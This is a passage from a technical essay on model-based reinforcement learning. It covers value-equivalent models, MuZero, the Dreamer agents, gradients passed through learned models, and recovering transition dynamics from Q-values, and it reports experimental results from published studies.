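| The room | 0 | 100 | 100 | B is worth 0.9, E is worth −0.9 |

If a model that predicts the sky has a hundredth of the error of one that predicts what bears on reward, training on prediction error will produce the sky model, even though it is useless for choosing a move.

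Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train a model to be accurate and then use it to collect reward, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee more reward. The researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that better fit recordings of expert behavior tended to earn more reward, but accuracy across the whole range of states had no clear relation to reward.

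Lambert and colleagues also took a cart model that earned a reward of 176, close to an expert's, and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering accuracy. The altered model predicted slightly better but earned 98. This deliberate search shows that such models exist, not that training often produces them. In ordinary training, however, reward and accuracy also peaked at very different times.

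A partial fix was to give more weight to transitions near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance.

### Models that give the same values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact account of what a planner needs from a model. For a policy π and a value function v, the Bellman update is

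T v(s) = average of [r + γ v(s′)]

where the average covers the actions that π picks and the next states that the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they give the same update in every state for every policy and function in those sets.

For example, suppose a move leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. X is worth 4, Y is worth 6, and a third state, Z, is worth 5. A model that always predicts Z is wrong every time, but it is value equivalent to the true dynamics here because both give an average value of 5.

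Adding policies or value functions to the sets rules out more models. In the example with 1,000 states and ten actions, the transition table has 10 million entries. One value function gives only 10,000 equations, one for each state and action, so many wrong models also satisfy them. About 1,000 independent value functions would leave only the true model.

Grimm and colleagues argue that a small model's capacity should go to the equations that planning uses. They prove that training for accuracy can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one, as in the sky example. They compared the two kinds of training on a four-room maze, a catching game and the cart with a pole, using deliberately undersized models. Value-equivalent training generally led to better policies, especially with the smallest models.

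The designer still has to choose the value functions. If the agent computes values as a weighted sum of d features, a model that predicts each feature's average at the next step is as good as a perfect one. These features play the same role as the φ in successor features.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, had already turned this idea into a loss. If P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the model's, the loss for a state and action is

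L = [Σ (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′)]²

If V is the same in every state, this loss is zero however wrong the model is. The agent doesn't know V until it has learned to act, so the original method guards against the worst V that the agent could represent. Farahmand's *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* uses the agent's current estimate of V instead. In each round, the agent collects data, fits the model so that predicted next states have the right average value under that estimate, and uses the model to update the estimate for the next round.

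These losses brought little gain with deep networks. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes keeping the squared prediction error but weighting the error in each part of the prediction by how steeply the value changes with that part. In the camera example, errors about the sky would have zero weight.

### How MuZero works

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three networks that they train together:

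- The representation network turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy, meaning a probability for each action.

To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of hidden states:

1. It encodes the current observation as the root of the tree.
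2. It moves down the tree, each time taking the action with the highest score, Q + c p √N / (1 + n). Q is the average value found behind that action so far, p is the policy network's probability for it, and n is how often the search has tried it. N is the number of tries for all actions at that point, and c is a weight that changes slowly.
3. When it reaches an action it hasn't tried, it runs the dynamics network once to get a reward and a new hidden state, and runs the prediction network on that state.
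4. It passes the new value back up the path, adding the rewards and discounting.
5. After 800 such simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, it picks a move, favoring those it tried most often.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and encodes the observation at the start. It then runs the dynamics network five times, using the actions that the agent really took. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss adds up three errors at each step:

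L = Σ [L(reward) + L(value) + L(policy)]

The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the reward over the next few steps plus the search's value estimate after them. The policy target is how often the search at that step tried each action.

The gradient flows back through all five runs of the dynamics network and into the representation network. No term in the loss compares a predicted hidden state with the encoding of the state the agent reached. Later observations affect the loss only through the targets the search computed from them. Hidden states can therefore take any form, as long as they lead to the right rewards, values and policies.

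In 2019 this was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, at Go, chess and shogi, even though only AlphaZero was given the rules. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human's. R2D2, the best model-free agent at the time, scored 1,921% and used almost twice as much experience. With 200 million frames per game, a version of MuZero that re-ran its search on old recordings scored 731%, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent.

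Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a similar network on Ms. Pac-Man with a Q-learning loss. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Because this version also didn't use search, the comparison doesn't show how much the learned dynamics contributed.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

A low MuZero loss should mean the model is nearly value equivalent, at least for the policies in its data. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this on the cart with a pole, a lunar landing game and Atari's Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total.

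Even for MuZero's own policy, the errors were close to zero over a few steps but grew with more steps. They were larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to play. Models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, except in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps. An agent can't use its model to find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value.

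He and colleagues then ran the search without the policy network's guidance, treating all actions alike and estimating values by random play inside the model. The search worked to some extent for the cart but failed completely in the other two games. With the policy network's guidance, the search did better than the policy alone in the cart and landing tasks, but the improvement was far smaller than with the true dynamics. The policy network apparently keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

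That may explain a result from the original paper. In Go, MuZero's search with its learned model matched a search with the real rules, even with 100 times the search time it had in training, and the policy network was guiding that search too. He and colleagues suspect that the model mainly helps by providing a richer way to represent values and policies. They studied three small tasks without randomness, so this remains a conjecture for larger games.

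Adding a prediction loss may make little difference. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that also training MuZero to reconstruct observations made its model slightly more accurate but didn't change its behavior in any important way.

MuZero's loss has another problem when the dynamics model makes random predictions, as Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. In the example with X and Y, a perfect model's prediction and the real outcome are each 4 or 6 at random. They differ by 2 half the time, so the average squared error is 2. The model that always predicts Z is off by 1 each time, so its error is 1, and the loss favors the wrong model. Subtracting the variance of the model's own predictions, which is 1 for the perfect model and 0 for the other, makes both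 losses 1.

The value estimates also become wrong, even if the model is perfect. The loss compares X's value with the value of whichever state really came next, so it pulls the estimates for X and Y towards 5. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training values on real states with an ordinary value loss. MuZero avoids both problems because its dynamics network is deterministic. They prove that such a model can give correct one-step values even in a random world. In their experiments, random models with a corrected loss still did better than deterministic ones in some environments.

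### The price of a single reward

A value-equivalent model can become useless when the reward changes. Suppose a new reward makes Z worth 0 but leaves X and Y at 4 and 6. The model that always predicts Z now gives the move a value of 0, while the correct value is still 5. A planner with the true transitions would need only the new reward, but an agent whose model predicts Z has to relearn the transitions, much as Q-learning has to relearn its values.

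A commenter in an online discussion about neural networks that play the board game Othello took this argument further. The commenter argued that an agent trained on reward until it plays perfectly will ignore any part of the board that doesn't affect the result, even if its designers gave it a world model, because that knowledge wouldn't increase its reward. The commenter imagined a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first move. The best agent would learn to press the button and learn nothing about Othello.

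Another commenter doubted that real training gets that far, since engineers stop long before a network converges. Many different networks can also produce the same perfect policy, and some of them use a world model. The first commenter agreed that a large pretrained model would probably keep most of what it had learned, but expected smaller models distilled from it to lose much more. The same commenter cited chess endgame tables as an example of perfect play without a world model. I find this unconvincing, because a program that uses such a table still needs the rules to work out which positions its moves lead to.

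The commenter also pointed out that adding a reconstruction loss is a simple way to keep the model from losing information about the board, because it makes representing the whole board part of the objective. This remedy comes from the defenders themselves, but it gives up the idea that reward alone should decide what the model contains.

Learning from reward alone also brings back the problem of too little training signal, because the model learns little from MuZero's loss until the agent finds its first reward. EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, adds a loss for predicting the next encoded state. He et al. expect losses with a richer signal to help most when data are scarce.

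### Leaving out detail without using reward

LeCun proposes choosing what the model keeps based on how predictable it is. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is the latent self-prediction described earlier, without the value loss.

A JEPA also needs protection from collapse, in which every state gets the same code. LeWorldModel, a recent example, adds a penalty that grows as the distribution of its codes, measured along many directions, departs from a standard bell curve. Collapsed codes would form a single spike, so the penalty would be large. The encoder must therefore put some information in the code, and it lowers the prediction error most by encoding what is predictable.

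This rule differs from relevance to reward. The table shows what each kind of training tends to keep when the code has limited space.

| Detail in the image | Reconstructing the image | JEPA | MuZero's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which room the agent is in | Kept if it fills enough of the image | Kept | Kept |
| Predictable changes in the sky | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Random flicker on the camera | Kept if strong | Dropped | Dropped |
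| A random signal, shown for one step, that reveals which door pays | Kept if it fills enough of the image | May be dropped | Kept |

A JEPA would still use capacity to represent the sky, and it could discard the one signal the agent needs. But its codes don't depend on any particular reward, so an agent can use them for many tasks.

Guez, Viola and colleagues, in *Value-driven Hindsight Modelling*, propose a compromise that uses the reward to choose which parts of the future to predict. They compare ordinary value learning to a baseball pitcher who hears only the score and never sees where the ball went. Their method has three parts:

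1. During training, a special value function sees the next few observations as well as the current state. It has to squeeze them into a short list of numbers, so it keeps what helps most in estimating the return.
2. A model learns to predict that list from the current state alone.
3. The ordinary value function uses the predicted list as an extra input.

Adding this to the best model-free Atari agent of the time raised its median score from 833% to 965% of a human's. The list still depends on the task's reward, so it would probably need retraining for a new task.

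### Recent tests of what to predict

Two studies favor richer prediction, though neither compares complete agents that differ only in what they predict. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), on a robot control model, found that predicting value alone was faster but less accurate than predicting value and future states together. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared ways of training the codes used by video-generating models. At equal reconstruction quality, codes trained to be predictable gave the most realistic images by most measures, especially when the generator had only two steps per image. The study did not test whether an agent could plan with the model.

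Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, tested planning more directly. They started a simulator from the same state many times and tried 300 different action sequences. This let them split a model's prediction error into two parts:

total error = error in the average outcome + error in the differences between outcomes

Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line, and two moves end at 1 and 2. A model that predicts 11 and 12 has a squared error of 100, but its predictions still lead to the right move because the error is all in their average, and the difference between them is correct. If a model predicts 1.5 for both moves, its squared error is only 0.25, but its predictions give no basis for choosing because they miss the difference between the moves.

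They applied this to DreamerV3, a world model that learns by reconstructing images, and to three kinds of world model that predict codes. The four tasks were pushing a block, moving between two rooms, reaching with a jointed arm and moving a cube. In 14 of the 16 combinations, most of the error was in the average. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices of action than correcting only the average, even though it left more total error. Correcting the average was not clearly better in any of the 16. In a separate test on LeWorldModel, however, correcting the average worked better for pushing the block and for one version of the reaching task, so the better part of the error to correct varies.

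Min and colleagues also removed the penalty that keeps LeWorldModel's codes from collapsing. The model's prediction error then fell about 10,000-fold, but it succeeded less often on every task.

Better prediction can't help if the codes themselves are a poor guide to progress. On the cube task, Min and colleagues replaced the predicted codes with the codes of the real outcomes, and for all five kinds of model the distance to the goal's code was still almost useless for telling which actions had brought the cube closer. Prediction was the problem in the reaching task, where the same replacement raised LeWorldModel's rank correlation with the true results from 0.46 to 0.98.

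Min and colleagues then retrained LeWorldModel's predictor with six losses, some designed to capture the differences between actions. Several improved its predictions of those differences, but the researchers could not confirm that any they tested in full planning made the agent succeed more often than ordinary squared error did with the same amount of training.

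## Can a policy be trained by gradients that pass through the model?

The planners in the previous section try actions in a model and compare the predicted outcomes. When the model is a neural network, a computer can also calculate how the predicted reward would change if each action changed slightly, and adjust the policy to increase that reward. This is the third way to combine prediction with the reward objective. In the online discussion, the commenter who favored models argued that backpropagation would then chain rewards backwards so easily that nobody would need to think about it.

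Gradients passed through the model can train a policy over short stretches of smooth motion. Over long or jerky stretches, they become useless even when they are calculated exactly. DreamerV3, the best-known agent that learns inside its own model, doesn't use them.

### The derivative over two steps

Suppose the state is a single number. A model f predicts the next state, and r gives the reward for arriving there. The agent starts in s₀, takes action a₀ to reach s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), then takes a₁ to reach s₂ = f(s₁, a₁). The predicted return is

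J = r(s₁) + γ r(s₂)

The second action affects only s₂, so

dJ/da₁ = γ r′(s₂) f_a(s₁, a₁)

Here f_a is the slope of the predicted state with respect to the action. The first action changes s₁ and, through it, s₂:

dJ/da₀ = f_a(s₀, a₀) [r′(s₁) + γ f_s(s₁, a₁) r′(s₂)]

where f_s is the slope of the next state with respect to the current one. Every further step adds another factor of f_s.

For example, let f(s, a) = 2s + a and r(s) = −s², so the agent should reach zero. It starts at 2 with both actions set to 0, and γ is 0.9. The model predicts the states 4 and 8 and a return of −73.6. The formulas give the return a slope of −36.8 for the first action and −14.4 for the second. Adding a tenth of its slope to each action gives −3.68 and −1.44. The predicted states become 0.32 and −0.8, and the predicted return rises to −0.68 without a stored value or a real trial.

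A policy network picks the actions, and the gradient continues from each action into the network's weights. The model's weights stay fixed during policy updates, since training could otherwise raise the predicted reward by making the model's predictions more optimistic. If the policy samples its actions, engineers write the action as a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s) ε) and treat the noise ε as a given input, so the action is differentiable with respect to the network's outputs μ and σ. Researchers call the result a pathwise or first-order gradient.

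### Two methods that need no derivative

A score-function gradient, also known as Reinforce, uses only the returns. Like GRPO, it makes a sampled action more likely if the return beat a baseline and less likely if it fell short. For a policy that draws actions from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, one sample's estimate of the slope is

(a − μ) / σ² × (return − baseline)

The score-function estimate works with discrete choices and discontinuous models, but it is noisy. Suppose an action consists of d numbers and the return rises by k for each unit added to any of them. A pathwise gradient gives exactly k for each number. The score-function estimate also equals k on average, but a single sample has a standard deviation of k√(d + 1), even with the best constant baseline. For a simulated body with 152 action numbers, that is about 12 times k.

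Searching over actions, as in model-predictive control, also avoids derivatives. But the agent has to search again at every real step, and each search takes longer as the model grows.

### From Dreamer to DreamerV3

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, introduced Dreamer, which did use pathwise gradients. It repeats four steps:

1. It trains a model on recorded sequences. An encoder turns each image into a short code, and the model predicts the next code and the reward.
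2. Starting from the codes of recorded states, it generates imagined rollouts with the policy's own actions.
3. It improves the policy by sending the gradient of the estimated returns back through the imagined steps, and fits a value function to the same returns.
4. It acts in the real environment and adds the results to its recordings.

On 20 control tasks with camera images, Dreamer averaged a score of 823 after five million steps. PlaNet, an earlier agent that searches over actions in the same kind of model, averaged 332. D4PG, a model-free agent, reached 786 after 100 million steps. The comparison with PlaNet doesn't show how much the gradients alone helped, because PlaNet also had no value function and didn't account for rewards beyond its horizon.

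Atari games posed a new problem, because there is no slope between "left" and "right". DreamerV2, from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, handles this with a trick called a straight-through gradient. The forward pass uses the choice the policy sampled, and the backward pass treats that choice as if it had been the list of probabilities. The result has little noise, but it is biased. The loss for the policy, or actor, mixes both kinds of gradient:

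L(actor) = −ρ (R − v) log π(a | z) − (1 − ρ) R

R is the estimated return, v is the critic's estimate of the value function, and z is the imagined state. The factor (R − v) is treated as a constant, and a further term rewards randomness. Setting ρ = 1 gives Reinforce, and setting ρ = 0 passes the gradient through the model. Reinforce worked substantially better on Atari, and gradients through the model worked substantially better on continuous control.

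*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which trains its policy with Reinforce for both discrete and continuous actions. No gradient from the policy's loss passes through the model's dynamics, so the model only supplies simulated experience, as in Sutton's Dyna.

That model has a recurrent network for memory and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. A decoder also rebuilds the image from the code. One loss term pulls the predicted code towards the real one, and another, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the real code towards the prediction. Both terms switch off when the mismatch falls below about 1.44 bits, so that training doesn't push the encoder to make its codes trivially predictable.

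Hafner and colleagues tested which signal mattered in 14 tasks. In separate tests, they stopped the gradients from reward and value prediction, or those from reconstruction, from reaching the codes. DreamerV3 relied mostly on reconstruction.

### Why it stops after 16 steps

DreamerV3 computes its return estimates backwards along each imagined rollout:

R(t) = r(t) + γ [(1 − λ) v(t+1) + λ R(t+1)]

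Here λ is 0.95, and R at the last step is the critic's estimate. The rollouts cover only 16 steps, counting the starting state, but γ is 0.997, so a reward 16 steps away keeps 95% of its weight. If an agent earns a steady reward, at most about 5% of its estimated return comes from imagined rewards, and the rest comes from the critic.

This is why the proposer objected earlier that the value problem returns inside the model. Rolling out far enough to do without the critic would take about 20 times as much computation and give prediction errors longer to compound. In the first Dreamer, a learned value function also made the results much less sensitive to rollout length, so there was less to gain from longer rollouts.

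Figures from the Dreamer models support the commenter's reply that steps in the model take little compute. On Atari, DreamerV3 trains on 1,024 recorded states for every 32 decisions it makes in the real game. If it imagines 15 steps from each state, it takes 480 imagined steps per real decision. DreamerV2 could run 2,500 rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor because it didn't have to generate images.

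Practice inside the model fixes the slowness but not the bias, because the critic still trains on its own estimates. The critic also learns the values of the imagined world, which reflect the model's mistakes. DreamerV3 limits the effect of those mistakes by also training the critic on real recordings, with 0.3 times the weight given to imagined experience.

### What agents that practise in imagination have achieved

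DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. The table gives scores from the earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). Each row compares DreamerV3 with a strong specialist method.

| Benchmark | DreamerV3 | Rival | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, 200 million frames (median, human = 100%) | 830% | MuZero, 693% | 180% |
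| 30 tasks in 3D mazes and rooms (human = 100%) | 71% | IMPALA, 66% with ten times the data | 36% |
| 18 control tasks, joint readings (maximum 1,000) | 871 | DMPO, 801 | 94 |
| 20 control tasks, camera images (maximum 1,000) | 861 | DrQ-v2, 770 | 94 |
| 26 Atari games, two hours of play (mean, human = 100%) | 125% | EfficientZero, 190% | 11% |

EfficientZero's lead is hard to interpret because it restarted levels early. Deep Sea tests systematic exploration. DreamerV3 scored zero on it, while an agent built for exploring solved it completely, so a good model alone doesn't lead an agent to a well-hidden reward.

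DreamerV3 learned from scratch to find diamonds in Minecraft, with a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones. In all ten training runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the other algorithms tested found any. At the end of training, the agents found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

DreamerV3's results against TD-MPC2 vary with the choice of tasks. The *Nature* paper reports that the two tied on 20 control tasks when given joint readings, and that DreamerV3 won when given images. In the MR.Q tests described earlier, TD-MPC2 was ahead with both kinds of input.

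*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which learns to play Minecraft without practising in the real game. It trains a video model with two billion weights on 2,541 hours of people playing. It then learns to imitate the players, freezes the model, and improves the policy on imagined rollouts. The policy's loss uses only the sign of R − v, so an imagined action becomes more likely if it did better than the critic expected, regardless of the margin. Again, no gradient passes through the dynamics.

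Over 1,000 hour-long episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built by fine-tuning the vision-language model Gemma 3 to imitate the same players made the pickaxe in 11%. The policy trained in imagination also beat Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, and its advantage over the imitating agents grew as the items got harder to obtain. The 0.7% diamond rate isn't comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because DreamerV3 had simplified crafting, faster digging and episodes half as long.

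### Exact gradients that are no use

The two-step formula contained one factor of f_s. Over many steps these factors multiply, and when the state is a list of numbers, each factor is a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces the failure of gradients in simulators and other repeated computations to this product. The product grows exponentially if the factors are typically above 1 in magnitude and vanishes if they are typically below 1.

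| Factor per step | After 16 steps | After 100 steps | After 333 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.00003 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 13,800 | 6 × 10¹³ |
| 1.5 | 657 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁵⁸ |

In a chaotic system, small differences in the state keep growing, so random differences between rollouts give very different gradients. Averaging N rollouts reduces the noise only by a factor of √N. If the noise is as large as the 13,800 in the table, reducing it to 1 takes about 190 million rollouts.

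Metz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a loss that has a small, fast ripple on top of a wide bowl:

l(x) = 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

The ripple is never more than 0.1 high, but its slope grows with w. At x = 5 the bowl has a slope of 0.1, and with w = 1,000 the ripple's slope swings between about −32 and 32. With random noise of 0.3 added to x, estimating the bowl's slope to within 0.05 takes about 200,000 samples by averaging exact slopes. A score-function estimate with a good baseline takes about 30, because it uses only the heights, which the ripple hardly changes. The proposer had suspected this, replying to the commenter that analytic gradients can blow up where larger changes still have predictable effects. However, the score-function estimate gets worse as the number of parameters grows.

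The same thing happened with a simulated four-legged robot. The loss looked smooth when Metz and colleagues averaged it over random seeds, but the variance of its gradients grew exponentially with the number of steps.

### Contact

Collisions, which occur in walking and grasping, cause a different problem. *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of throwing a ball as far as possible when there is a wall in the way. If the ball hits the wall, it sticks. A slightly higher throw then ends at the same distance, so the slope is exactly zero, although a much higher throw would clear the wall. Averaging the slopes of more such throws still gives zero.

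One experiment compared gradient descent on the true problem with gradient descent on two neural networks trained to approximate it. One network used ReLU, a standard activation function with a sharp corner. The other used SimNorm, which splits a layer's outputs into groups and makes the values in each group positive and sum to 1.

| What the gradient passed through | Error of the approximation | Shortfall from the best throw |
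|---|---|---|
| The true problem | 0 | 16.85 |
| ReLU network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| SimNorm network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The least accurate approximation led to the best throw because it had smoothed the jump into a slope. This is a toy problem with one starting point, but engineers meet the same conflict in real simulators. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) explains that softened contact gives smooth gradients, but their variance becomes large as the contact becomes realistically stiff. A collision doesn't always make the noise grow without limit. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a simulated chain bounced once off a wall and flew away, and the spread of its gradients stopped growing after about 40 steps.

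### Policies that exploit the model's mistakes

A policy trained in a model can learn to exploit the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts a reward for walking into a wall, the policy learns to walk into the wall. Pathwise gradients add another risk because models are trained to predict outcomes, not the derivatives of those outcomes. A ripple in the model's predictions that is too small to affect their accuracy much can still dominate the gradient, as in the example above.

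An agent that keeps collecting data can correct such mistakes. Dreamer 4 doesn't collect new data, so it has two safeguards. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one it learned by imitation. The model learns its dynamics only from a uniform sample of the recordings, because the imitation loss uses recordings in which players succeeded, and a model trained on those would predict success too often.

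### PWM against TD-MPC2

Georgiev and colleagues built their agent, PWM, around smoothness. It borrows its model from TD-MPC2, which predicts codes and rewards and has SimNorm layers. TD-MPC2 trains its policy on the slope of a Q-function for the current action, and then searches for better actions with the model as it goes. PWM sends gradients through 16 imagined steps instead:

maximise Σ γʰ r(z_h, a_h) + γᴴ V(z_H)

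where V is a learned value function and H is 16. It does no search when it acts.

PWM used a model with 48 million weights, trained on recordings of up to 80 control tasks, and earned up to 27% more reward than TD-MPC2. It needed 9.3 minutes of training per task on one GPU. On a set of 30 tasks, it did about as well as DreamerV3 agents that had each trained on a single task in the real environment. Part of its advantage over TD-MPC2 may come from training a separate policy for each task, since TD-MPC2 used one policy for all of them. PWM did poorly when it had to learn a single policy for all the tasks.

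In another test, on five walking robots, PWM also beat SHAC, which sends gradients through the true simulator instead of a learned model. When the researchers made the contact stiffer for one of the robots, SHAC's reward fell by 48% while PWM's barely changed. PWM struggled on the largest body, which has 152 action dimensions.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that engineers should make world models smooth rather than accurate. On one of the robots, the models with less smoothing had lower prediction error but led to worse final policies. But accuracy still matters. PWM's policies needed better-trained models than TD-MPC2's did, and on a double pendulum, a chaotic system, training the model to predict 16 steps ahead gave more useful gradients than training it to predict three.

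### Which one contains the other?

MuZero trains its model as part of value learning, using only the loss on rewards, values and policies. Dreamer 4 and PWM train the model once, then learn a policy and a value function inside it for each task. If the reward changes, they can keep the model and learn a new policy without new experience, provided they can predict the new reward. TD-MPC2 falls between these approaches. It trains its model on prediction and its value function on recorded data, then uses both in a search.

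DreamerV3 also belongs with Dreamer 4, because reconstruction is the main influence on its codes. But its model alone would help little on a long task. In Minecraft, 16 steps last less than a second, while experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Almost all of DreamerV3's information about those 20 minutes comes from its value function.

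## Do agents trained only on reward learn the transitions anyway?

Designers built dynamics models into the agents in the previous section. Defenders of value learning sometimes argue that this is unnecessary, because a network that learns to earn enough different rewards learns the transitions anyway. Recent theorems support this for agents trained on many varied goals. But an agent trained on a single reward may learn very little about the transitions, and an agent that does learn them may not use them.

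### What one goal leaves out

In a maze where only the exit gives a reward, a square d steps from the exit has the optimal value γᵈ. With γ = 0.9, every square six steps away has the value 0.53. Suppose an agent stands at a crossroads where the moves left and right both lead to squares six steps from the exit. Each move has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.48. If the two moves swapped destinations, no Q-value in the maze would change.

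Letcher and colleagues start from this maze. The agent's values show that both moves bring it closer to the exit, but not where either one leads. If there were a second goal at the end of the left-hand corridor, the two squares would have different values, and the agent's Q-values for that goal would show which move goes left.

### Inverting the Bellman equation

Q-learning uses transitions to work out values. Letcher and colleagues take the values as given and solve for the transitions. Let M(s′, g) be the worth of arriving in state s′ when the goal is g:

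M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g)

The Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g)

where the sum is over the possible next states. Anyone who has the agent's Q-values and policy and knows the rewards can compute everything here except P. For a given action in a given state, each goal supplies one linear equation, and the unknowns are the probabilities of the next states. Written for all goals at once, the system is MP = Q.

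Take the move discussed earlier that leads to X or Y with equal probability, and never to Z. Under the first goal, arriving in X is worth 4, in Y 6 and in Z 5, so the move has a Q-value of 5. If x, y and z are the unknown probabilities, then

4x + 6y + 5z = 5
x + y + z = 1

These equations only establish that x = y. They would hold if the move always led to Z, or if it led to each state with probability one third. We can then add a goal that gives a reward of 1 for reaching Z, which the agent can't reach from X or Y. The move has a Q-value of 0 for this goal, so z = 0, and x and y must both be one half.

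For larger problems, Letcher and colleagues use a method called P-learning:

1. Pick a goal, a state and an action, and look up the agent's Q-value.
2. Let a candidate model predict the next state, and use the agent's own values to work out what arriving there is worth.
3. Adjust the model to shrink the gap between that worth, averaged over the model's predictions, and the Q-value.

The Q-values stay fixed, so the training target doesn't move as it does in Q-learning. The method needs no new experience, because the next states come from the candidate model. With too few goals, the learned model depends on the starting guess. For example, with only the first goal above, a model that starts by giving each state a one-third chance would never change, because those probabilities already give 5.

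### How many goals it takes

A deterministic world needs far fewer goals to reveal its transitions, because each action leads to only one next state. In the small world of six states, before the agent found G, arriving at A was worth 0.81, at B 0.9, at C 1, at D 0.73, at E −0.9 and at F −1. These values all differ, so the Q-value of 0.81 for the move from D shows that the move leads to A, and the other four Q-values identify their next states in the same way. Anyone who knew the rewards could therefore have worked out the whole dynamics column of that world from the values for one task.

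Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, had found much the same thing for a single value function. In a deterministic world, rearranging the Bellman equation gives the value of the next state:

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r(s, a)) / γ

This is 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 for the move from D, and only A has that value. It is (1 − 1)/0.9 = 0 for the move from B, which fits both C and F because the agent has learned of no reward after either. Adamczyk suggests using several value functions in such cases and keeping only the states that fit all of them.

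Adamczyk also proves that recovery works if the error in the values is below roughly a quarter of the smallest gap between the values of two states. This condition is strict in long tasks. In the earlier example of a goal 1,000 steps away, one step changed the value by only about 0.0004, so the error would have to stay below 0.0001.

The conditions that Letcher and colleagues prove sufficient depend on the kind of world:

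| World | Goals that suffice | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic | 1 | Almost any reward function works, but a reward at a single square may not |
| Finite, random | As many as there are states | The rewards must differ enough, as when each state is the goal once |
| Finite, with at most N possible outcomes per move | N − 1 if the possible outcomes are known, 2N − 1 if not | Almost any reward functions work |
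| Continuous, deterministic, with d numbers per state | 2d + 1 | Bell-shaped rewards, very smooth values, and episodes that don't end at the goal |
| Continuous, random | A whole region of goals | Bell-shaped rewards, and one policy whatever the goal |

The maze is one of the exceptions in the first row. Adding a little random noise to its rewards almost surely gives every state a different value, and then one goal is enough. In continuous worlds, engineers commonly use a reward of 1 within a fixed distance of the goal and 0 elsewhere. With these rewards, the guarantee holds only if the goals cover the whole state space.

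In random worlds, an agent trained only on reward may need a variety of rewards to learn the transitions. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for any number of states from four upwards, some worlds have transitions that can't be worked out from a single reward, even with the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor. An agent trained on one task in such a world hasn't learned the transitions, however good it is at the task.

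An agent with many goals can get a model from its Q-values, but it has to learn about as much as an agent that learns a table-based model directly. Exact Q-values for as many goals as there are states fill a table as large as the dynamics table, though a network can compress both.

### Models recovered from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested this on FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells in four connected rooms. They trained agents with deep Q-learning on a few goals and extracted a model from their Q-values. Then they trained a new policy inside that model for two tasks new to the agents, which included cells that end the episode with no reward.

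| Version of FourRooms | Result of a move | Training goals | Return on the unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One cell in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | The chosen direction half the time, otherwise a turn to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As in the first version, but four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

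The first two results were easier to get because the one-goal agent trained on rewards with added noise and, in the windy version, the extraction method was given the information that a move could only end in the same cell or a neighbouring one. The third result used 20 goals, although the theory guarantees success only with 68. Twenty were probably enough because most moves in that version have a single outcome.

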